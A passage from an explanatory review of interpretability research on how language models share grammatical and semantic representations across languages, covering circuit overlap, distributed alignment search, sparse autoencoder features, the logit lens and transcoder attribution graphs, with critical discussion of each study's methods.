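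Neither model size nor accuracy in a language explained the correlations in a smaller set of follow-up tests, and instruction tuning made no consistent difference. In BLOOM-1B7, which has checkpoints from different stages of training, the correlations tended to rise as training went on, so the overlap seems to develop gradually.

### Whether the shared heads do the same thing

To study what the heads do, Gidi and colleagues measured where the 20 strongest heads in each language attend just before the model produces the ending. They divided the prompt into three parts: the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else.

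The heads attend more to the subject pronoun in languages where the verb's form depends on it, as an account based on agreement would predict. In conjugating languages, the heads identified with minimal-pair recovery gave the pronoun 0.288 of their attention, compared with 0.177 for the heads identified with target-logit recovery in languages without agreement. Using target-logit recovery for both groups hardly changes the comparison (0.291 against 0.177). Even in conjugating languages, most of the heads' attention, almost 0.69, went to the rest of the prompt.

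The researchers then compared the attention of heads in the top 20 for both languages. The mean similarity between languages was about 0.93 with either measure. This is evidence that the heads play similar roles in both languages, but it is weaker than it looks.

One problem is that three broad categories leave little room for differences. A head that attends to the word "verb" looks identical to one that attends to the colon before the pronoun, because both fall under "everything else". Most heads also give that category the largest share, which makes their profiles alike. Cosine similarity, a common measure for comparing such profiles, is 1 when two of them have the same proportions. By a rough calculation from the published averages, it is 0.98 between the profiles of the conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which Gidi and colleagues present as clearly different. Averages hide differences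 between individual heads, so 0.98 is not a proper baseline for 0.93, but heads with a high score need not have the same function.

The other reason is that the comparison includes only heads that are already important in both languages. If Spanish and Hungarian had five of their top 20 heads in common, the score would describe those five and leave out the other 15 in each language. It can show whether the shared heads behave alike, but not whether the two circuits do.

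### How the design affects the result

Several other choices in the experiment make sharing easier to find, including the standard prompt. The model completes a line from a conjugation table with the same layout in Polish as in Greek, and some heads may respond to that layout. The layout cannot fully explain the sharing, since the Swedish and Chinese prompts also use it and produced low correlations, but ordinary sentences might still engage other heads. The pronoun in these prompts also comes directly before the verb, and Mueller and colleagues found that models show a different pattern across layers when other words separate the subject from the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested sentences with that separation, so the two studies may partly describe different mechanisms.

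The rule about last tokens probably has a similar effect. It removes many verbs whose stems change and keeps those where the model only has to choose an ending, which makes the task more uniform across languages than it is in real text. The rule keeps the two runs aligned for patching, but it limits the result to a convenient subset of verbs.

Using absolute values can also inflate the correlation. A head that promotes the right ending in Italian and suppresses it in Turkish counts as equally important in both, although intervening on it would have opposite effects.

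The effect of leaving out the feed-forward layers is harder to judge, because nobody has measured how similar they are across these 29 languages. Smaller studies suggest that the omission biases the result towards sharing. In Gemma 2B, English and Spanish differed most clearly in late feed-forward neurons, and in Qwen2-0.5B the late feed-forward layers formed the English past tense but contributed almost nothing to the Chinese task. An analysis limited to attention heads may therefore miss the components where languages differ most.

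Requiring the model to answer correctly prevents poor performance from being mistaken for a separate mechanism, but it creates a more general bias by restricting the comparison to cases where the mechanism worked. A circuit found in those cases may not explain the model's failures.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured this problem in English. They took circuits for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, replaced everything outside each circuit with average values, and compared the circuit's answers with the whole model's. The four circuits they tested this way matched the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. The original circuit from Wang and colleagues reproduced 15% of the errors, even though it accounted for 96% of the model's average preference for the right name.

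Models tend to make errors when they are nearly undecided, so a small disturbance could turn a wrong answer into a right one. To check for this, Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers with equally narrow margins, and a gap remained on the name task. They also restored 63 of the head-position combinations that the original circuit had left out. The circuit then reproduced 75% of the errors in a new set of sentences, up from 14%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Many of the errors therefore depended on components that researchers had excluded because they weren't needed for correct answers.

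No one has run this test on agreement in the 29 languages, but the same bias could be serious there. Models make more grammatical errors in languages with little digital support, where researchers might also most want to apply a correction found in English. Even if a model uses the same heads to produce the right ending in Latvian as in Spanish, those heads may not be responsible when it produces the wrong one. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their result as an account of successful conjugation.

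### Reasons the overlap could be too low

Some methods in circuit research can instead make languages look more different than they are. Patching one head at a time, as Gidi and colleagues did, tests whether that head's clean output is enough to move the answer, but not whether the model needs the head. If two heads can do the same job, small differences between prompts may make one look more important in Czech and the other in Polish.

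In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed that such differences can mislead. They looked for circuits in five English-language Pythia models and varied only how common the words in the prompts were. In a task that required copying a sequence, the circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and visibly different. Yet circuits found with one group of words generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller test on English subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern.

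This matters for comparisons between languages because words in less common languages are often rare in the training data. For that reason alone, their circuits could look different from the Spanish one even if the computation is the same. A low correlation between two languages is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

### A check with whole sentences

In a separate study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B pairs of whole sentences, one in which the verb agreed with its subject in number and one in which it didn't. They recorded the individual values in the residual stream, which they call units, and selected the 1% that differed most between the correct and incorrect sentences.

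Across 90 languages, the overlap between these sets ranged from zero, for pairs such as Tamil and Breton, to 72%, for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Two random sets would overlap by about 1%. For 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, the overlap rose with grammatical similarity (rank correlation 0.46), which fits the idea that shared grammar encourages shared machinery. An average over mostly European languages can't show such a wide range. Of the 24 conjugating languages in the study by Gidi and colleagues, 20 are Indo-European, and the other four are Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish.

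Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that ablating such units lowered accuracy on English grammatical judgements by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect varied widely between models and was strongest in Gemma. They compared languages only by overlap, so their work has the same gap as that of Gidi and colleagues. For agreement, the direct evidence of causal transfer comes from the English direction that changed Spanish verbs in Gemma, and from *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026), which studied agreement through learned subspaces.

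## Three grammatical constructions across fifteen languages

The English direction that changed Spanish verbs in Gemma worked on two verbs in two related languages. In August 2026, Boguraev and colleagues tested causal transfer much more broadly, across three grammatical constructions and fifteen languages in all. They learned an intervention in one language and applied it unchanged in others.

### Learning a direction and swapping along it

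Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole vector. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which changes only part of the vector. Boguraev and colleagues use the simplest version of DAS, which looks for a single direction in the residual stream that carries one property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural.

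1. Take two sentences that differ in that property, such as "The man near the cabinet" (the base) and "The men near the cabinet" (the source). Run the model on both and save the residual stream vectors, b and s, at the same layer and position.
2. Start with a random direction a, of length 1, and replace b with a new vector:

   b_new = b + (s·a − b·a) a

3. Let the model finish its run on the base sentence from b_new, and measure the probability of "are", the verb that fits the source.
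4. Adjust a slightly so that "are" becomes more probable, leaving the model's own weights alone. Repeat with more pairs.

The dot product s·a measures how far s extends along a, so the formula replaces the base vector's value along a with the source's and leaves the rest of the base vector unchanged.

In two dimensions, suppose the base is b = (2, 1), the source is s = (1, 8) and the direction is a = (0.6, 0.8). Then b·a = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and s·a = 0.6 + 6.4 = 7. The swap adds 5 times a to b, which gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5). The result has a component of 7 along a, the same as the source. Along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to a, its component is still 1, the same as the base, while the source's is −4. If a encodes grammatical number, the model now represents a plural subject in an otherwise unchanged sentence.

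The direction does not have to match any single neuron. Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network that mixes its two inputs by rotating them 20 degrees. Swapping one neuron's value gave wrong answers, but swapping the value along the rotated axis gave the right answer every time.

To test transfer, the researchers apply the direction they learned from English to pairs of sentences in another language, such as Italian. Only a then comes from English, while b and s come from Italian. Success therefore shows that the model encodes number along the same axis in both languages, but not that it uses the same values on that axis. Suppose singular and plural subjects sit at 2 and 7 in English but at 4 and 1 in Italian. The swap would still work in Italian, but adding the English difference would move an Italian subject the wrong way. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's test was stricter in this respect,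 because they added an English direction to Spanish runs.

DAS also carries a risk because it trains the direction on the same outcome that researchers then use to judge it. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding directions on 29 English tasks. In Pythia-1B, DAS had an average effect of 10.74 on the scale described below, against 3.66 for a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations. But DAS was also good at forcing arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs. When the scores were adjusted for this, DAS scored 3.34 and the probe 4.24. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which the problem of dormant pathways also affects patches along a single direction.

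### The sentences, the models and the controls

| Construction | Paired sentences | Expected continuations | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man / The men near the cabinet | is / are | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | James / Mary lied because | he / she | 13 |
| Object extraction | I know that / what she saw | the / full stop | 7 |

In "I know what she saw", "what" is the object of "saw", so the sentence can end there. After "I know that she saw", the verb still needs an object, such as "the dog". The pronoun task is a less strict test of grammar, since "James lied because she told him to" is correct if an earlier sentence mentioned Mary.

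No construction is tested in all fifteen languages. The number task includes eleven European languages and Farsi, and object extraction includes only English, French, German, Dutch, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian. Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the three non-Indo-European languages, appear only in the pronoun task. The evidence for transfer across very different grammars therefore comes from that task, which depends less on grammar than the other two.

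Two of the four models were explicitly trained on many languages: mGPT (1.3 billion parameters, 61 languages) and tiny-aya-base (3.4 billion parameters, more than 70 languages). The other two, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, were trained on general web text. All four handled the sentences well, with at least 90% accuracy in 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction.

Boguraev and colleagues learned a separate direction for every layer and every position in the sentence, then tested it on 100 new pairs. They measured the effect with the log odds-ratio from *CausalGym*:

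odds = log( [p(is) / p(are)] before the swap × [p(are) / p(is)] after it )

A score of 0 means the swap had no effect. If the swap lowers the probability of "is" from 0.8 to 0.1 and raises that of "are" from 0.1 to 0.8, the score is log(8 × 8), or about 4.2.

The experiment had three controls. The first kept the sentences but scored unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give", instead of "is" and "are". A direction specific to number should not affect the choice between them. In the second, the researchers applied each construction's direction to the other two, where it should also have no effect. The third used new but grammatical continuations, such as "has" and "have", and a direction for number should affect the choice between these.

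### How far the directions carried over

In every model, construction and position, directions from one language had significantly larger effects in other languages than in the first two controls. The swaps also took effect in a similar order across languages. They had the most effect at the early words in the early layers and at the last words in the late layers, as one would expect if the model passes the information along the sentence.

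These tests show that some transfer occurs, but not that it is complete. In object extraction, the directions affected other languages about as much as they did in the two agreement tasks, but they affected their own language much more, so a smaller share of the effect carried over.

Language family predicted the amount of transfer poorly. Only 13 of 36 comparisons showed significantly higher transfer within a family, such as from Italian to French, than to all languages, and none of the 13 involved object extraction. The researchers also grouped languages by their patterns of transfer and calculated a silhouette score, which is near 1 when languages are close to the rest of their family and below 0 when they are closer to other families. The scores ranged from −0.44 to 0.54, and many were near 0.

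Grammatical similarity predicted transfer better. Boguraev and colleagues calculated the typological distance between each pair of languages from grammatical descriptions in lang2vec, a database that records properties such as word order as numbers. They fitted a regression for each position, allowing for overall differences between models, between source languages and between target languages.

| Construction | Change in odds score per standard deviation of typological distance |
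|---|---|
| Number agreement | −0.432 to −0.577 |
| Pronoun gender | −0.320 to −0.498 |
| Object extraction | −0.544 to −1.04 |

All nine coefficients were negative and highly significant. Because the score is a logarithm, an extra standard deviation of distance divides the typical odds ratio by about 1.4 for the weakest coefficient (−0.320) and by about 2.8 for the strongest (−1.04).

The steepest slopes may be partly an artefact of pairing languages with themselves. Boguraev and colleagues do not state whether the regression excludes these pairs. If it includes them, seven of the 49 pairs for object extraction have a distance of zero and a very large effect, which would steepen the slope even if transfer varied little across pairs of different languages.

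The regression found no main effect of model size, although the researchers had expected smaller models to share more. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because some of the coefficients for size (up to 0.55) were as large as those for distance, and with only four models, all between about 1 and 3.4 billion parameters, size is hard to separate from differences in training. Distance was a slightly stronger predictor in the larger models at some positions in the agreement tasks.

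Languages that transferred strongly to others also tended to receive strong transfer from them, with correlations of 0.70 for number, 0.89 for gender and 0.44 for object extraction. Boguraev and colleagues call these languages "hubs" and found that they tend to be grammatically close to the others in the sample. They play down the amount of training data as an explanation. Its correlation with a language's role as a hub was only about 0.2 for number and object extraction, but it was 0.72 for gender, not far below the 0.85 for grammatical closeness. Each correlation is based on only 7 to 13 languages, so the researchers treat these figures as suggestive.

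### Whether the direction only translates words

Because the test sentences are close translations of each other, the swap could work in Italian even without a shared representation of grammatical number. The English direction might represent the difference between the particular words "is" and "are", and the model might store *è* and *sono* along the same direction only because they translate those words.

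Geiger and colleagues encountered a similar problem in one of the first uses of DAS. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found what looked like a representation of the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". On closer inspection, it consisted of two separate representations that encoded which words were present.

Boguraev and colleagues give two replies. The first is the control with new continuations, which they took from Kumon and Yanaka's *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). That paper reported that DAS results in English changed considerably when the test sentences used new vocabulary, while activation patching gave consistent results.

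This reply is convincing for number agreement. Directions learned with "is" and "are" also influenced the choice between verbs such as "has" and "have" in other languages. The effect was significantly larger than in either of the first two controls, in all four models and at all three positions. A direction that encoded only the words "is" and "are" would not have this effect. However, the subjects were still translations of those used in training, so a stricter test would also use new nouns.

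For object extraction, the reply mostly fails. The effect on new continuations was significantly larger than on random words in only 4 of 12 comparisons, and at the position of "that" or "what", the difference was not significant in any model. The translation explanation is also most plausible at this position, because it contains only those two words or their equivalents, and a direction that distinguished them would be enough. The researchers attribute the results to the small number of languages and the very large effects within each language, which make transfer look small by comparison. Both are reasonable explanations for an inconclusive test, but neither rules out translation. The researchers could not run the test for pronoun gender because no other pronouns would work in every language.

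Their second reply is unconvincing. They argue that translation alone would not produce more transfer between grammatically similar languages, but their own analysis found that such languages also share more cognates (words with a common origin) and more tokens. A model might well align the words of Italian and French more closely than those of Italian and Russian, which would produce the same pattern. The evidence therefore favours a shared representation of number, but does not settle whether the representations of the other two constructions are shared.

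Even for number, a shared direction does not mean that the whole mechanism is shared. Kumon and Yanaka point out that different attention heads can write similar information into the residual stream, and an analysis of the stream alone would miss the difference. DAS also shows only the contrast that researchers build into the sentences. Arabic, for example, has a dual for exactly two things as well as a singular and a plural. Boguraev and colleagues note that an English number direction might work less well in Arabic, but the method would not show how the model represents the dual.

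### Shared grammatical features in sparse autoencoders

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) had already obtained similar results with a different method. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, they trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and of Aya-23-8B, which was trained on 23 languages. They then looked for features that represent gender, number, tense and other grammatical properties in those 23 languages, which include Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese.

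For each property and language, the researchers trained a probe to detect the property from the model's activations, then listed the 32 SAE features that most influenced the probe. The Jaccard overlap between languages reached 0.5 for some properties, which for two languages would mean sharing about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Overlap was about as high in Llama as in Aya, so shared features do not seem to require balanced training data.

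The features were not completely specific to one property. On average, pairs of properties shared 13.9% of their multilingual features, rising to 40.6% for singular number and masculine gender, which many languages express in the same word.

Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated every feature that was influential in at least two languages, and the average performance of the Llama probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter of these features still lowered performance to 64%. A small set of widely shared features therefore carries most of the information that the probes use.

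But the probe is the researchers' own classifier, and the model may not use the same information when it writes. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output. In a more direct test, they set a single feature to an extreme value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other properties. This is evidence of causal transfer, since the same feature worked in several languages. However, they had to tune the strength of the intervention for each property and language, and the output was sometimes nonsense.

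Boguraev and colleagues chose DAS partly because SAE features are unstable. SAEs trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to a feature in the other SAE was at least 0.7.

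This figure probably overstates the problem for Brinkmann and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs with 131,000 features, about four times as many as Brinkmann and colleagues used. Smaller SAEs agree more, as do SAEs of the type that Brinkmann and colleagues used. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that unstable features also matter less, since the features that reappeared in nearly every run carried most of the information relevant to the model's predictions. Those recurring features more often described phrases and syntactic roles, while the unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. The unstable features also lay within much the same region of the activation space in each run, so each SAE seems to divide a common region differently.

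Instability therefore casts doubt on the exact overlap scores and on any claim that one numbered feature is *the* model's representation of gender. It weakens the broader finding less, because within a single SAE the same direction still responds to gender in many languages.

A more serious concern is that the SAEs were trained mostly on English. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 93% of its performance in English and 81% in Chinese. Even good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reliable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to it in reconstruction, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50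 million tokens, 29% matched. An SAE that never learned the features specific to Chinese would have to describe Chinese with features it had learned from English, which could make the two languages look more alike than they are in the model.

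## Whether models reason in English or in a shared representation

Llama-3-8B shares features for grammar between languages, but researchers disagree about what such sharing means. A model might represent a concept such as "flower" in a form that belongs to no language. Or it might convert a French or Chinese sentence into something close to English, work on that, and convert the result back. In both cases the same components would be active in every language, and an intervention developed in one language could work in another. But a model that works in English could lose distinctions that English doesn't make.

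### English words in the middle layers

Much of the evidence comes from a technique called the logit lens. A model normally makes its prediction only after the last layer. It has a stored output vector u for each token, and the token's logit is the dot product of u with the residual stream vector h:

logit(token) = u · h

A standard function, softmax, then converts the logits into probabilities. The residual stream vector has the same length after every layer, so a researcher can apply the same calculation to the vector after, say, layer 40 of 80. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

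In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to three sizes of Llama 2, the largest with 70 billion parameters. English makes up about 90% of the model's training data and Chinese only 0.13%, which is still 2.6 billion tokens. In the main task, which did not require English, the prompt gave four words with their translations, such as French *neige* and Chinese 雪 ("snow"), and the model had to translate a fifth, such as *fleur* ("flower"). The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could read off the probabilities of 花 and "flower" at every layer.

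In the first half of the layers, neither "flower" nor 花 had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply. It then declined, and 花 overtook it near the end, spiking in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in all three model sizes and when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. Tests with French, German and Russian gave consistent results.

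The exception was a task in which the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. The Chinese word's probability rose together with that of its English equivalent, while in the other languages the English word's probability still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenisation may explain the difference, because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

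### Two readings of the same result

After examining how much of the residual stream the logit lens can detect, Wendler and colleagues rejected the idea that Llama 2 translates *fleur* into "flower" and then into 花. Only the part of the residual stream that aligns with the output vectors affects the logits. They measured this part as "token energy", which compares that alignment with how closely the output vectors align with each other.

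| Layers of Llama 2 70B | Prediction through the logit lens | Token energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Spread almost evenly over the vocabulary | About 20% |
| 41–70 | Concentrated on a few tokens, mostly English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Concentrated on a few tokens, mostly Chinese | Rises to about 30% |

Most of the vector in the middle layers holds information that doesn't immediately affect the predicted word. Wendler and colleagues propose that these layers represent concepts, and that the concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the training data contained much more English.

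An invented example with two dimensions shows how this could produce the English words. Let the first number in a vector stand for the concept of a flower and the second for language, with English negative and Chinese positive. Suppose the output vector for "flower" is (3, −1) and the one for 花 is (2, 2), so the English word has a stronger link to the concept. A middle layer holds (4, 0), which represents the concept with no language component. The logits are 12 for "flower" and 8 for 花, and if these were the only two tokens, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 98%. A later layer adds (0, 3) to make the output Chinese. The logits become 9 and 14, which gives 花 a probability of more than 99%.

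The logit lens can only describe a vector as a mixture of tokens, even when the vector represents something that isn't a word. It would show English words in the middle layers whether the model was working in English or in a concept space close to English, so distinguishing the two requires an intervention.

### Moving a concept between languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether a model represents a concept separately from the language expressing it. They gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts, one translating "book" from German to Italian and the other translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 such pairs.

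| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) |

Patching at layers 12 to 16 changed the output language but not the concept. By then, the last token already encoded the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book, which comes from earlier tokens. The later layers therefore used the concept from the prompt being patched, which was about a lemon. This suggests that the model determines the output language before the concept, at least in this task. Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of factual recall found the opposite order.

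This experiment doesn't show that the concept itself is independent of language, because the model might store "book in German" as one inseparable item and have a separate procedure for each pair of languages. To test this, the researchers patched a different position, the last token of the word to be translated, at a given layer and all later ones. When the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", so it had combined a concept from one prompt with an output language from the other.

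They then replaced the single patch with an average over five prompts, each with the same concept in a different language (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian). If each vector is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l, the average is:

average = c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅) / 5

Averaging over languages keeps the concept part and blurs the language parts together, and it raised the probability of the right Chinese word. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be a mix of five different items, and translation should have suffered. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not have this effect. Averaging over languages also helped in other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was deliberately trained on multilingual data.

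The main experiment's result is slightly weaker because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so the average contained a trace of the Chinese word itself. In a further test that avoids this problem, the researchers patched averaged concepts into a prompt that asks for a dictionary definition. Llama 2 7B could write an English definition from an average of Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean. By an automatic measure of similarity to reference definitions, the results were about as good as those from ordinary prompting, or better.

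This causal transfer of meaning between languages is hard to reconcile with separate concepts for each language. It is less useful for deciding whether the shared form is English, because if the model converted all five words into a vector for the English word "book", their average would be that same vector, and the model could translate it just as well. The test words were also simple, and many named things that can be pictured, which have close equivalents in most languages. Words such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, would be a harder test of a shared concept space, but Dumas and colleagues did not study them.

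### The case for English

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) argues that models make their main word choices in a representation closest to English. The study used whole sentences instead of single-word answers. When Llama 3.1 70B continued the French sentence *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'…* ("The boat sailed smoothly on the…"), the logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. It showed no English equivalents for small grammatical words such as *du* and *le*.

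Researchers had four models generate 720 sentences and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the layers before the model wrote it. For Mandarin, the figure was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. The figure falls as the number of languages the researchers list for each model's training rises, from one for Gemma to 23 for Aya. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Mixtral and Llama also differed in French and German, which are well represented in the training of both.

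These counts have the same weakness as the original logit lens result, because a concept space near English would also produce them. A useful comparison would be how often the lens shows a third language, such as German words while the model writes Dutch.

The steering experiment is stronger evidence. A steering vector is the difference between a model's activations on two kinds of text, such as sentences about love and sentences about hate:

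v = h(love) − h(hate)

Adding a multiple of the vector for "love" to a model's residual stream makes the model more likely to write about love. Schut and colleagues computed such vectors for 72 words in five languages and used them to steer sentences in each language, adding a second vector to encourage the desired output language. They counted a trial as successful if the sentence was coherent and contained the target word. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the representation space were universal, vectors from all languages should work about equally well.

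That argument assumes all the vectors are equally accurate. A model trained mostly on English probably represents English sentences more precisely, so an English vector may be a more accurate estimate of a concept all the languages share. The averaging experiment makes this plausible, because combining several languages seemed to remove noise. If an average of French, German, Dutch and Mandarin vectors steered a model as well as the English one, accuracy would be enough to explain English's advantage. If the English vector still worked better, that would support an English-centred space.

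Some other results from Schut and colleagues fit the idea of a shared space quite well. Vectors for the same concept in different languages were fairly similar, though part of each was specific to its language. The researchers also mixed the English and Dutch activations for "the capital of Canada" in varying proportions. Mixing did not greatly reduce accuracy and mainly changed the language of the answer, though the models tended to answer in English.

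### Tracing "the opposite of small"

The logit lens and patching show what a vector contains at a given layer, but not how the model computed it. A cross-layer transcoder gives a more detailed picture. An SAE reconstructs a model's activations, whereas a transcoder imitates the computation in the feed-forward parts. From the vector h that enters the feed-forward part of a layer, it calculates a set of features z, most of which are zero:

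z = ReLU(E·h + b)

E and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature can contribute to the output of the feed-forward part in its own layer and in every later one. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is:

output₃ ≈ D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + D₃z₃ + constant

Here the D's are learned matrices that specify what each layer's features contribute to layer 3. This lets a concept that stays relevant through many layers appear as one feature instead of a near-copy in each layer.

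Researchers use these features to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. They hold the attention patterns fixed, calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the predicted word, and delete the weak connections, leaving a diagram of the route from the input to the answer. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't explain why an attention head attended to a particular word. Any errors in the transcoder also carry over into the graph.

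Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from Anthropic. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. According to Anthropic, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. Together, these features activated a representation of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question.

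The researchers tested this account by swapping one part of the computation at a time. They changed the operation from finding an opposite to finding a synonym, changed the operand from "small" to "hot", and replaced the features for one language with those for another. Each swap changed the answer as expected. For example, changing "small" to "hot" produced a word for "cold". The operation, operand and output language were therefore separable, and the interventions worked across languages. However, the test used one short question with a one-word answer, and these parts might be less separable in longer or more ambiguous text.

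Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku still favored English. Its shared features were connected more directly to English output words, while words in other languages depended more on features specific to the output language. English thus seems to be the default output. This could explain why the logit lens so often shows English words in the middle layers, since it may be reading the prediction before the language-specific features have taken effect.

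Larger models may share more of their features between languages. Anthropic reports that the shared proportion is more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model. This comparison of overlap covers only two models, so it is weak evidence for a general trend.

### Models trained with and without English

Haiku's training data had a fixed mixture of languages, so experiments on Haiku can't show whether shared features depend on a dominant language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, posted in November 2025 and revised in February 2026, addressed this question by varying the mixture. The researchers trained 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text. They trained another model on equal amounts of the four languages other than English. All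 the models used a tokeniser trained on equal amounts of the five languages.

For each transcoder feature, they found the texts that activated it most strongly and calculated the share p of these that came from each language. They then computed a multilingual score:

score = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

A feature active only in French scores 0, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. A feature equally active in two of the five and inactive in the rest scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

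The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, whatever the proportion of English in the training data. The model trained without English followed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B behaved similarly, but a set of four-layer models did not, so a model may need a certain number of layers to separate these stages.

Shared middle layers do not require English as a pivot, since a model that has never seen English can have them too. A dominant language could still become the centre of the shared space. The training mixtures can't test this, because English is the only language that dominated any of them. A model trained on 90% Chinese would be a better test. If the dominant language does become the centre, that model's middle-layer representations should be closer to Chinese than to other languages.

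The score also measures only how widely a feature is active, so a feature for the end of a sentence would score high in every language without representing any shared meaning. The attribution graphs help by showing which features led to an answer. When the models completed "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" and its translations, these included groups of multilingual features in the middle layers. The researchers grouped the features by hand, partly from automatic labels, and checked some of the groups by intervening on them. For prepositions and other grammatical words, the graphs remained mostly specific to one language, which agrees with Schut and colleagues' logit lens findings.

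In the late layers, a small number of features were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in a given language. These features appear to set the output language, using information from features in the early layers. Setting the late features for one language to zero and adding those for another substantially raised the rank of the word in the new language among the model's predictions. Making it the top prediction usually required changes to other features or a search for the right strength, so the late features are part of the mechanism but probably not all of it.

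The study reports that 77% to 89% of the features specific to one language are also specific to another, which is hard to reconcile with its own definition. It counts a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the texts that activate it are in that language, so a feature can be specific to two languages only if its texts are split exactly in half between them. The percentages must therefore measure something else, and they are not evidence of how much the languages share.

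### How late layers can hide shared meaning

Haiku used the same features for smallness and oppositeness to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, although its answers ("large", *grand* and 大) have no tokens in common. Features for the output language are most prominent in the last few layers, so a researcher who compared only those layers could find a low Jaccard index and wrongly conclude that the model solves the problem separately in each language.

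In Gemma 2B's agreement circuit, English and Spanish similarly share a signal for grammatical number but differ more in the last layer. Researchers therefore need to compare languages layer by layer and intervene before language features dominate. Looking only at the middle layers is not enough, because a model can represent the right concept there and still fail to produce the right word in a language it handles poorly.

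The two experiments on output language seem to give conflicting results about when the model represents it. Dumas and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B represents the output language by its middle layers, before the concept, while the transcoder study found most of the language features in the late layers. These findings can both be true if the model encodes the output language early and uses that information late, when it converts a concept into a word.

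### Neurons and directions for particular languages

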